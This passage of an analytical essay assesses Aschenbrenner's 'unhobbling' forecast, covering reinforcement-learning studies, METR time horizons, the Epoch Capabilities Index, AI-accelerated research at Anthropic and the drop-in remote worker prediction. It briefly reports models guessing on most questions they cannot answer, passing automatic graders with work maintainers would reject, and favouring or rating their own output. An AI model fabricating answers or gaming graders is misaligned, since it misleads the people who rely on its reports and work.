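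If the ability is latent, a better way of sampling might bring it out without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that a method favouring answers with high overall probability under the base model matched reinforcement learning with one attempt per problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the method added 2 to 4 points on easier maths problems, where training added 13. On the AIME, it was no better than always taking the most likely next word. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) reached a similar conclusion. Reinforcement learning brought limited gains when it trained a model to concentrate on its own likely answers, and much larger gains when it rewarded correct answers. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from information about which answers are correct, which the base model does not supply.

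### Problems the base model never solves

Training on final answers gives no guidance when every attempt fails, as in the example of 16 wrong answers. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identified problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, then went back to reinforcement learning. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 points on average, while the version with worked solutions raised it by 9.8 points over the base models.

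*Select and Improve* (2026) isolates the reason with a synthetic experiment. Researchers taught some models to reason only forwards from the facts, some only backwards from the goal, and some both ways. Reinforcement learning taught the models that knew both strategies to pick the one that suited each problem. The models with only one strategy got better at using it on longer problems, then stalled at about 60% and 50%.

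The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create an ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by Sun, Cao and colleagues. They adapted a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colours on their tapes. They invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in pre-training. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters failed every problem of one type, with 128 attempts at each.

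Training with an all-or-nothing reward achieved nothing, as expected, so Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved under 1% of the problems. Its success rate then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%, including on test problems it had not been trained on.

Almost any new skill is a combination of old ones, so a defender of the latent view can't show that the ability was already there just by arguing that the model knew how to write and trace programs and only had to combine those skills. If an ability counts as latent even when the model fails 128 times in a row and needs hundreds of practice problems with partial credit, the word no longer distinguishes unlocking an ability from teaching it. Programming is also well suited to training, because software tests give partial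 credit automatically, and few other kinds of work have anything similar.

### What it costs

R1-Zero supports Aschenbrenner's point that unhobbling costs little compared with pre-training. Its training took about 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which Guo and colleagues estimate cost $202,000. Turning the same base model into the finished R1 took another 46,000 GPU-hours. These figures exclude the team's earlier trials on a smaller model.

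R1-Zero wrote 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million in all. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would have been about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion used in pre-training, and most answers were far shorter. This comparison is rough because a chip takes longer to write a token than to process one in pre-training, so the share of computing time was higher than the share of tokens.

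That low share may not have lasted at the leading labs. Sutskever repeated hearsay that spending on reinforcement learning had overtaken spending on pre-training by late 2025, and the arithmetic makes this plausible. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the cost of pre-training, a hundredfold increase only doubles the total bill, but a further tenfold increase brings it to 11 times the cost of pre-training. A lab can therefore scale up this training cheaply for a while whether it is unlocking an ability or teaching one, so a low early cost is weak evidence for Claim 2.

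How much additional training helps is also uncertain. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, extending training from 150 steps to 450 raised the one-attempt score by 16 points on the practice problems but only 3 on new ones. This probably understates what a large lab can achieve, because their model went through its 2,000 practice problems about 29 times, while R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times. R1-Zero kept improving on the most difficult level of the MATH benchmark, from about 55% to 90%.

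### How far the gains spread

DeepSeek's results allow a comparison of two models trained from the same base model. V3 had ordinary post-training, including instruction training, while R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The finished R1 had several rounds of both, with extra data on writing and general questions.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
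| GPQA (science questions) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile) | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero improved a lot on maths, programming contests and science questions, all of which have short answers or tests that a program can check. It hardly improved at fixing real software bugs, although that also involves programming. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. R1-Zero's low scores on code editing and following instructions are partly due to its lack of chat training. If the training had only brought out reasoning ability already in the base model, that ability should have helped more with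 the bugs.

Controlled studies find that gains from training extend to some problems beyond the training set, but only up to a point. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate maths skills often scored over 69% on each one, but did not improve on problems that combined finding common divisors with finding the roots of polynomials. They also stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new kind of solution. Sun and colleagues likewise found good transfer to harder versions and new combinations of a task, but poor transfer when the task needed an unfamiliar idea.

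Models seem able to learn to combine skills through practice. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to a target number. The models could then solve puzzles with more numbers, and with solutions of a shape they had not seen in training.

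### One environment at a time

To train a model on office work or software with reinforcement learning, developers have to build an environment, which is a simulated workplace with tasks, tools and an automatic check of the result. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that models get good at what they can practise and that labs now add skills one at a time. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds environments and says each one takes an engineer a week and corrects one failure observed in a leading model.

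Reed attributes AI models' fast progress in programming to their training data. The internet contains programmers' actual work, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions of the work. A model can write good advice about a board game and still play it badly, because it has read commentary but has not practised winning. Reed also doubts that simulated tasks can make up for the missing data, since a lab cannot easily tell whether a simulated negotiation went well. Even in programming, he says, project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

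If Reed is right, "unhobbling" is a poor name for most recent gains. But building skills separately does not have to be slow. At one engineer-week each, 10,000 environments would take 200 engineers about a year, which a large lab could afford. His point about checking is harder to answer, because extra engineers don't help if nobody can define success. Reed concedes that he may underestimate how well reinforcement learning generalises, and the broad gains Epoch AI found from reasoning training are some evidence that he does underestimate it.

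Ryan Greenblatt has said that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need little original thinking. One researcher tried to confirm this using METR's time-horizon tasks. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 features, such as whether an agent could check its own score. The researcher then checked whether four leading models did better or worse on tasks with each feature than the human completion time would predict. Almost none of the features made a clear difference.

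This is weak evidence against Greenblatt, because nearly all of METR's tasks are software problems with automatic grading, which leaves out the work on which the contrast should be greatest. The analysis also couldn't tell whether agents do well on easily checked tasks because of the checking, the extra training or both, since labs train most heavily on those tasks.

### Which gains fit, and a cleaner test

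Gains from better prompts fit Claim 2, as do most gains from short reinforcement learning on small models. R1-Zero fits it on cost, but only partly on generality. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, the worked solutions in Cai and colleagues' experiment and the factory puzzle do not fit, because the models became able to solve problems they had failed in hundreds of attempts. Developers have not published how much training they used for computer use and long programming jobs, so outsiders can't tell which view those gains support.

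None of these studies applied the full set of new methods to a large old model. METR came close in its 2024 work on GPT-4, but it could add only scaffolds and limited fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a small comparison across model generations. They gave the same training to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024 and two Qwen models from 2025, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The older model started from a much lower score. All three gained about 13 points on a set of 500 maths problems, but the odds of success rose 1.7-fold for the older model and 2.2-fold and 2.6-fold for the newer ones. The older model did respond to the training, as the latent view predicts, but it benefited less by this measure.

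A cleaner test would start with a large base model from 2022 or earlier, before reasoning written by other models was common on the web. Researchers would first give it the best current prompts, tools and scaffold without changing its weights. Before any reinforcement learning, they would also give it many attempts at every problem and check its reasoning as well as its answers. They would then add reinforcement learning in stages equal to 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of its pre-training compute, testing it after each stage on both the tasks it practised and unrelated ones. If the ability was already in the model, most of the gain should arrive by the 1% stage and appear on unrelated tasks too. If each tenfold increase in training brings a similar gain, and only on practised tasks, new training is the better explanation.

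The test also needs a control for what the base model knew at the start. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a small version of this, in which researchers fine-tuned a base model to strengthen or weaken a piece of knowledge before reinforcement learning began. The change strongly affected how well the later training worked. Doing the same with a skill such as planning a week of work would be much harder, because nobody knows how to remove such a skill cleanly.

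## Whether the gains came as jumps

Claim 4 is about timing, so it can be true whether a fix unlocks an existing ability or teaches a new one. Aschenbrenner made it about usefulness, not test scores, but a fix that lets a model do something it couldn't do before should also raise its scores, so test results are relevant to the claim.

A model can improve sharply on one benchmark while its average across fifty hardly changes. The average can also jump above its earlier trend once and then rise at the old pace, or its pace can change permanently. These last two cases are easy to confuse at first. Suppose an index has been rising by 8 points a year. A one-time jump of 8 points puts models one year ahead of the earlier trend, and they stay one year ahead. If the pace instead doubles to 16 points a year, models are also one year ahead after the first year, but they are five years ahead after five.

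Removing a single constraint should produce a jump. A lasting change of pace needs a steady supply of new fixes, or some other cause.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known aggregate measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours.
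2. An agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve uses the logarithm of the task's length, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, so it can be written as

odds of success = (h/t)^k

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and k = 1, the odds on a half-hour task are 4 to 1, or 80%. On an eight-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20%.

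A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success varies among tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What the number leaves out

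The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, can be graded by a program, and don't require talking to colleagues. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

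The people who set the times also had no background on the projects. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and someone who knew the code would often be faster. An eight-hour horizon is therefore well under a day's work for an experienced employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from models' benchmark scores with those that two AI companies measured on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Naam criticizes the extrapolations, not METR's direct measurements, and the companies may not define a task as METR does. Still, the gap is large enough that a jump in the time horizon may correspond to a much smaller change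 in the work models can do.

### Doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. If the horizon doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) in a year.

Ryan Greenblatt applied this kind of analysis to the first reasoning models in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (August 2025). Because labs were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, he had thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by then, but they had reached a little over two hours. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but neither the extra reinforcement learning nor several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced a very large jump. The data also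 fitted a one-time bump when o3 came out, followed by a return to close to the old pace.

Later estimates put growth at a faster rate. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, fits a doubling time of 129 days to METR's data from 2023 to April 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post using the larger task set METR adopted in early 2026, gives a tenfold yearly increase from 2024 onward.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
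|---|---|---|
| Historical average, as of August 2025 (Greenblatt) | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 (Greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August (Greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| 2023 to April 2026 (Globaia) | 129 days | 7.1 times |
| 2024 to early 2026 (*METR time horizons now 10x/year*) | About 110 days | 10 times |

The difference between the first and third rows compounds, so after two years a 210-day doubling time gives an 11-fold increase and a 135-day doubling time gives a 42-fold one. Some of the difference in doubling time may come from the tasks, because METR's newer set has more long ones and leaves out some that were flawed.

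Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years. From GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, that rate would have given about five hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026), and by February Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 performed well above its author's expectations, and Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again.

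When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Globaia puts the frontier at roughly 17 hours in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about the same model, extrapolated a horizon of 87 hours. A horizon of 17 hours would be half a doubling over Opus 4.6, an ordinary step for two months, while 87 hours would be almost three doublings, the biggest jump in the series. METR's tasks can't show which estimate is right, though the post notes that the model completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

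By November the measurement problem affected more than one model. In METR's latest update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

One possible reason for the speed-up is that reinforcement learning at first used little of labs' computing budgets, so they could scale it up quickly. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does, so *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The speed-up would then be temporary, lasting a couple of years, which is longer than Aschenbrenner's step.

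### An index of many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same one. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

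Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90%, and finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. It also lists the scores of individual models, from which the pace in the last column is calculated.

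| Model | Released | Index | Points per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 23 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 27 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 14 |

The first reasoning models stand out because the best score rose by 12.3 points between June and December 2024, compared with about 4 at the old pace of 8 points a year. The extra 8 points or so equal about a year of progress at that pace. Afterwards the index kept rising at 10 to 14 points a year, slower than during the burst but faster than before it. These rates are rough because the scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch AI's range for o1-preview, for example, runs from 129.7 to 139.7.

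The trend bends in April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. That gap could come from fitting a line with one bend, which can't show a sudden rise. If a jump did occur, the best fit would spread it over the surrounding months, which can move the bend earlier.

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis did allow for sudden rises, and it found a jump followed by faster progress on three of four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted scores up to six months later. Separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models predicted best on those three measures, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on any single measure, so the data don't rule out a gradual speed-up.

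Epoch AI also warns that several changes happened within a few months. Models began to write out long reasoning, labs used more reinforcement learning, and developers let models use much more compute per answer. The result was one jump of about a year's progress, concentrated in maths and programming, which can't be credited to any one of these changes. Because all three count as unhobbling in Aschenbrenner's sense, the jump is still the best evidence for Claim 4 in the aggregate record.

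Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the index in November 2026, about 20 points above the best score a year earlier. The difference is approximate because Epoch AI recalculates all scores when it adds models and tests. Globaia leaves open whether the latest rise was a one-off.

### How a steady gain can look abrupt

Epoch AI's maths index uses a formula that shows how smooth progress can produce a sudden leap on a particular test. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

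1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a = 1 and let ability rise in equal steps from 4 units below the difficulty to 4 units above it. The chance of a correct answer goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Each step in ability is the same size, but the score gains 10 points, then 38, then 38, then 10.

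Scores on a benchmark whose questions are similarly difficult will barely change for a while, then jump, then level off. GPT-4o scored 12% on a maths exam and o1 scored 74%, a rise that took place on the steep part of such a curve. The index combines tests that reach their steep parts at different times, and over the same period it rose by less than it would have in two years at the old pace.

A pass mark makes gains look even more sudden. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, gives an example from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, models reached the gold-medal standard but all failed problem 6, usually the hardest. In July 2026, several systems scored the full 42 points. AI went from failing the hardest problem to solving it in a year, while its result on the whole paper rose from five problems out of six to six.

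Averages can also hide jumps in particular skills, so a smooth average is weak evidence against them. If a fix gives models one new ability, such as operating a browser, and only two of fifty benchmarks test it, the index hardly moves, though the change may matter a great deal to users. Progress was uneven in Cotra's review of forecasts from January 2026, with maths well ahead of the forecasts, playing and designing games somewhat ahead, and video and organising events roughly on track.

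*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, because a small increase in score may correspond to a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If so, the question of whether progress has sped up has no clear answer, since an acceleration on one scale can be a steady trend on another.

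The objection is strong against raw scores but weaker against the time horizon, which is measured in hours. Even there, going from one hour to two may not be as big an advance as going from one month to two. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The time horizon and the index both show faster progress from some point in 2024, and such different scales are unlikely to agree by accident. They could still share a bias, since both lean towards work that a program can check.

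### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a recent change of pace comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including scores of unreleased models.

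Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress since October 2025, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia gives the two rates as about 15 and 29 points a year. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has partly been catching up, but it is too low if the rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

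Part of the rise looks like a jump from one bigger model, Mythos Preview, which in Aschenbrenner's scheme is a scale-up and not unhobbling. Anthropic fitted a line through its models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend, while the later but smaller Opus 4.7 was only one point above it.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart to separate the jump from the trend. A jump at Mythos alone doesn't fit the data, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits well. Three writers for the publication Scheme, whose argument Globaia summarises, say that a one-time jump explains the data as well as a continuing feedback loop does. If a bigger training run caused the jump, they put the true speed-up at 1.2 to 1.5 times.

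METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI helping with the research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. This makes the assessment weak evidence for unhobbling, because AI that helps researchers can speed up every part of model development, including pre-training research, data cleaning and experiments. A year of doubled progress could come entirely from better base models, without anyone removing a constraint from existing ones.

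Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help researchers would need for effective compute to grow at twice its old pace. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Developing new methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and output grows with the square root of each, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts this at 4 to 9 times, and then at perhaps 10 because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

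The match is encouraging, but it depends on assuming that labour and compute matter equally, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. The calculation also uses a single term for better methods, so it can't separate improvements to the base model from fixes applied after pre-training.

Unhobbling may have contributed indirectly. The agents that now write much of Anthropic's code are products of reinforcement learning, tools and scaffolds, and without those fixes they could not have sped up the research. But this mechanism differs from the one in Claim 4, and it would produce a rising pace of progress rather than a jump.

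METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. A new fix could have been one of them. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

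## The forecast of a drop-in remote worker by 2027

Aschenbrenner expected AI agents to become drop-in remote workers by the end of 2027. A company would onboard such an agent like a new hire, give it the usual office software and leave it to work alone on projects that take a person weeks. His early example was Devin, though he admitted that he didn't know how well it worked in practice. Anthropic's agents helped to speed up its research in 2026, but agents can do that without being drop-in remote workers.

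The same chapter makes two other forecasts for 2027. The first is AGI, which he defined as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The second is that models would automate basically every job that people can do remotely, although he allowed that regulation and social choices could slow the spread of AI in medicine and law. His larger argument needs only the first, because he thought that automating AI research would be enough to set off a feedback loop.

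The researcher forecast is also the most likely to come true early. AI labs know how to train and supervise agents, and a program can score much of their work. A wholesaler that wants an agent to deal with its suppliers has neither advantage. Evidence from inside the labs therefore tests the researcher forecast directly but the drop-in worker forecast only indirectly.

### The objections of 2024

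Kannegieter, writing in August 2024 for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, thought none of the obstacles was inherently unsolvable but argued that together they would take longer to overcome than Aschenbrenner allowed. He suggested that even with a decade's delay, Aschenbrenner's timeline would be earlier than the average prediction of AI researchers, who in one survey gave a 50 percent chance of automating AI research by 2060.

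His central objection was that language models can't reason about anything new. He pointed out that GPT-4 never got above 10% on arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits, and that the best score on the ARC puzzles was 43%, against 84% for people. Later results have undermined this objection. By the end of 2024 o3 had scored 88% on ARC-AGI, and by late 2026 models were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so they can't have copied the proofs from their training data. The arithmetic was always a weak example, since a model can use a calculator. Kannegieter replied to such fixes that giving a model tools doesn't teach it when to use them or which results to trust. That was true, but further training has since taught models much of this, at least in maths and programming.

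His point about invented facts has held up better. A research agent that even occasionally makes things up and then builds on them soon produces nothing useful. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figure for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. These rates exclude questions the model got right, so 59% doesn't mean that most of Astra's answers are wrong. The gap between the two models suggests that developers can reduce guessing, which counts against Kannegieter's view that it is built into the technology. But one of the strongest models available still guesses more often than not when it doesn't know the answer, which is a serious fault in an agent that works unsupervised for weeks.

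Kannegieter also expected good public text to run short around 2028, and he noted that most expertise has never been written down. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has eased the shortage of text, because models generate their own training data. It does little to supply the unwritten expertise, whose absence is also why long context alone did not solve onboarding.

Other sceptics in 2024 doubted that a few fixes could turn a chatbot into an agent. They argued that giving a model millions of tokens to think with is no use unless it stays on track, and that Aschenbrenner's remedy amounted to a sentence about "a small amount" of reinforcement learning. In December 2024, after seeing o3's results, one of these critics conceded that Aschenbrenner had apparently known more than he could say.

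That concession was a little too generous. Reinforcement learning did teach models to stay on track for hours, which the critics had doubted. But it's much less clear that this took only a small amount of reinforcement learning. The critics also complained that models lose track of what they are doing over a long job, and many failures on long computer tasks still happen this way.

### Agents at work inside the labs

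The best evidence for the researcher forecast comes from Anthropic. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in October (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). Long Yue of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that the share was already above 80% in May. Daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the same filing.

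Neither number measures how much of an engineer's job Claude does. The share reflects only who wrote the code. An engineer who tells an agent what to build, rejects two versions and accepts the third has written none of it, though the result depended on their judgement. The volume of code is also a poor guide to output. Long Yue reports that engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but that staff in an internal survey estimated their output with Claude Mythos Preview at about four times what it would be without AI. Even the fourfold figure may be too high, since people judge their own productivity badly.

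A second measure is closer to the forecast because it tracks who led the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026), about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

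The 26% figure has two weaknesses. Claude led the work under human supervision, so the figure doesn't measure how many jobs Anthropic could hand over completely. Anthropic also used ratings from its own models, so Claude was helping to judge its own work. The speed of the rise may be misleading too. If a job is counted as Claude's once Claude does most of it, a gradual shift in the work can produce a sudden jump in the figure. Still, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is hard to attribute entirely to these problems, and a similar rise over the next year would bring the researcher forecast within reach.

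Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents working interactively with staff were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even employees in non-technical jobs half the working week. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can deliver, and that employees respond by building tools to monitor them.

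A company with true drop-in workers would have this problem less, if at all, because a manager doesn't read every draft a competent employee writes. On the other hand, Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, as one would expect if agents were taking over beginners' tasks. This change coincided with the growth in agents, which suggests but doesn't prove that one caused the other. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes agents that hand each other "hours of work", whereas Aschenbrenner's worker would handle weeks of it. The essay also says that AI designing its own successor unaided is "not there yet".

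In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). This figure and Anthropic's 90% could both describe the same way of working, since Anthropic's measures who wrote the code and DeepMind's measures whether anyone had to step in. The 88% is more useful here, because a drop-in worker is by definition one that nobody has to steer. By late November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

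### Tests on real work

Epoch AI ran the test most like hiring a model, and published the results on 17 November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded their output by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task.

GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade was 65% and Claude Fable 5.2's was about 82%, although the two models score roughly the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre.

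On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a reason for caution about Anthropic's use of its own models as raters. These are faults of judgement rather than a lack of tools or reasoning time, and a model that can't tell its good work from its bad won't correct itself while working alone for a month. But the bar was high, because Epoch AI's staff specialise in studying AI, and plenty of employers would be pleased with an agent that scored 82% by their own demanding standards.

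The *Remote Labor Index*, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, covers a wider range of jobs. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with a median length of about 11 hours. At publication, the best agent delivered acceptable work on 2.5% of them. That result predates every model in Epoch AI's test, so it is a baseline for 2025 rather than a guide to what agents can do now. The rate was very low even though models were already doing well on programming tests.

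The two tests cover different kinds of work, and Aschenbrenner's broadest forecast, the one about nearly all remote jobs, includes both. Epoch AI's tasks consist mostly of reading, analysis and writing, which suit language models. Many of the freelance projects end in a building plan or a video, so the agent has to operate specialised software and then look critically at the result. Long office tasks on a simulated computer fall somewhere between the two kinds. The best reported rate of full completion on those tasks was 41.7%, on a version of OSWorld 2.0 that Anthropic had modified.

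### The sonic boom

Aschenbrenner argued that models short of a drop-in worker need a great deal of tedious integration ("schlep") before a company gets value from them, because someone has to change the workflows and build software around the model. A drop-in worker needs very little, since it fits into a role the company already has for a person. If unhobbling goes faster than integration, the drop-in worker will arrive while companies are still struggling to integrate earlier models, and the economic value of AI could then jump, which he called a "sonic boom".

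Suppose a job costs a company $60,000 a year. A partial system saves 20% of that, or $12,000, but costs $30,000 to integrate, so it takes two and a half years to pay for itself. A drop-in worker saves 80%, or $48,000, and costs $2,000 to set up, so it pays for itself in about two weeks. Most companies would skip the partial system and buy the drop-in worker. Total spending would therefore stay low while models improved, then rise sharply once drop-in workers became available.

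Revenue is public, but it is a crude test of this because customers may pay for systems that bring them little, or get far more than they pay for. The table shows Anthropic's annual run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year. The first and last figures are from Faisal (2026), *AI Is Now Building Itself*, and the middle two are from Long Yue.

| Date | Run rate | Growth per month since the row above |
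|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | – |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 20% |
| End of June 2026 (expected) | $50 billion | 33% |
| October 2026 | $81 billion | About 15% |

Growth sped up sharply in the first half of 2026, then slowed. Fortune's report on the company's November filing shows the same pattern in actual sales, which rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The surge coincided with much better coding agents, which somewhat supports the idea that usefulness can jump. But it fits the sonic boom poorly, because the agents that brought in this money were the intermediate kind, which people direct and check, and companies were supposed to find those slow and costly to adopt. Programming is probably a special case, since programmers can install an agent themselves and already keep their work in files it can read.

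A boom could still come in other kinds of office work, where integration is harder, but Aschenbrenner's newer forecast doesn't depend on one. In a November 2026 letter to investors, he predicted that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic would pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, November 2026) estimates that this requires about sevenfold growth in roughly a year, or 15% to 18% a month. Anthropic grew about 15% a month between June and October 2026, so the forecast requires growth to continue at that pace or slightly faster from a much larger base, but no sudden jump.

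The letter describes two ways to reach $1 trillion a year. AI could capture about 3% of the roughly $30 trillion that the world pays its white-collar workers, or 50,000 companies could each spend $20 million a year on Claude. Either way, customers would have to treat the agents as a substitute for staff, and the tests on real work don't yet support doing so.

### What the scorecards make of it

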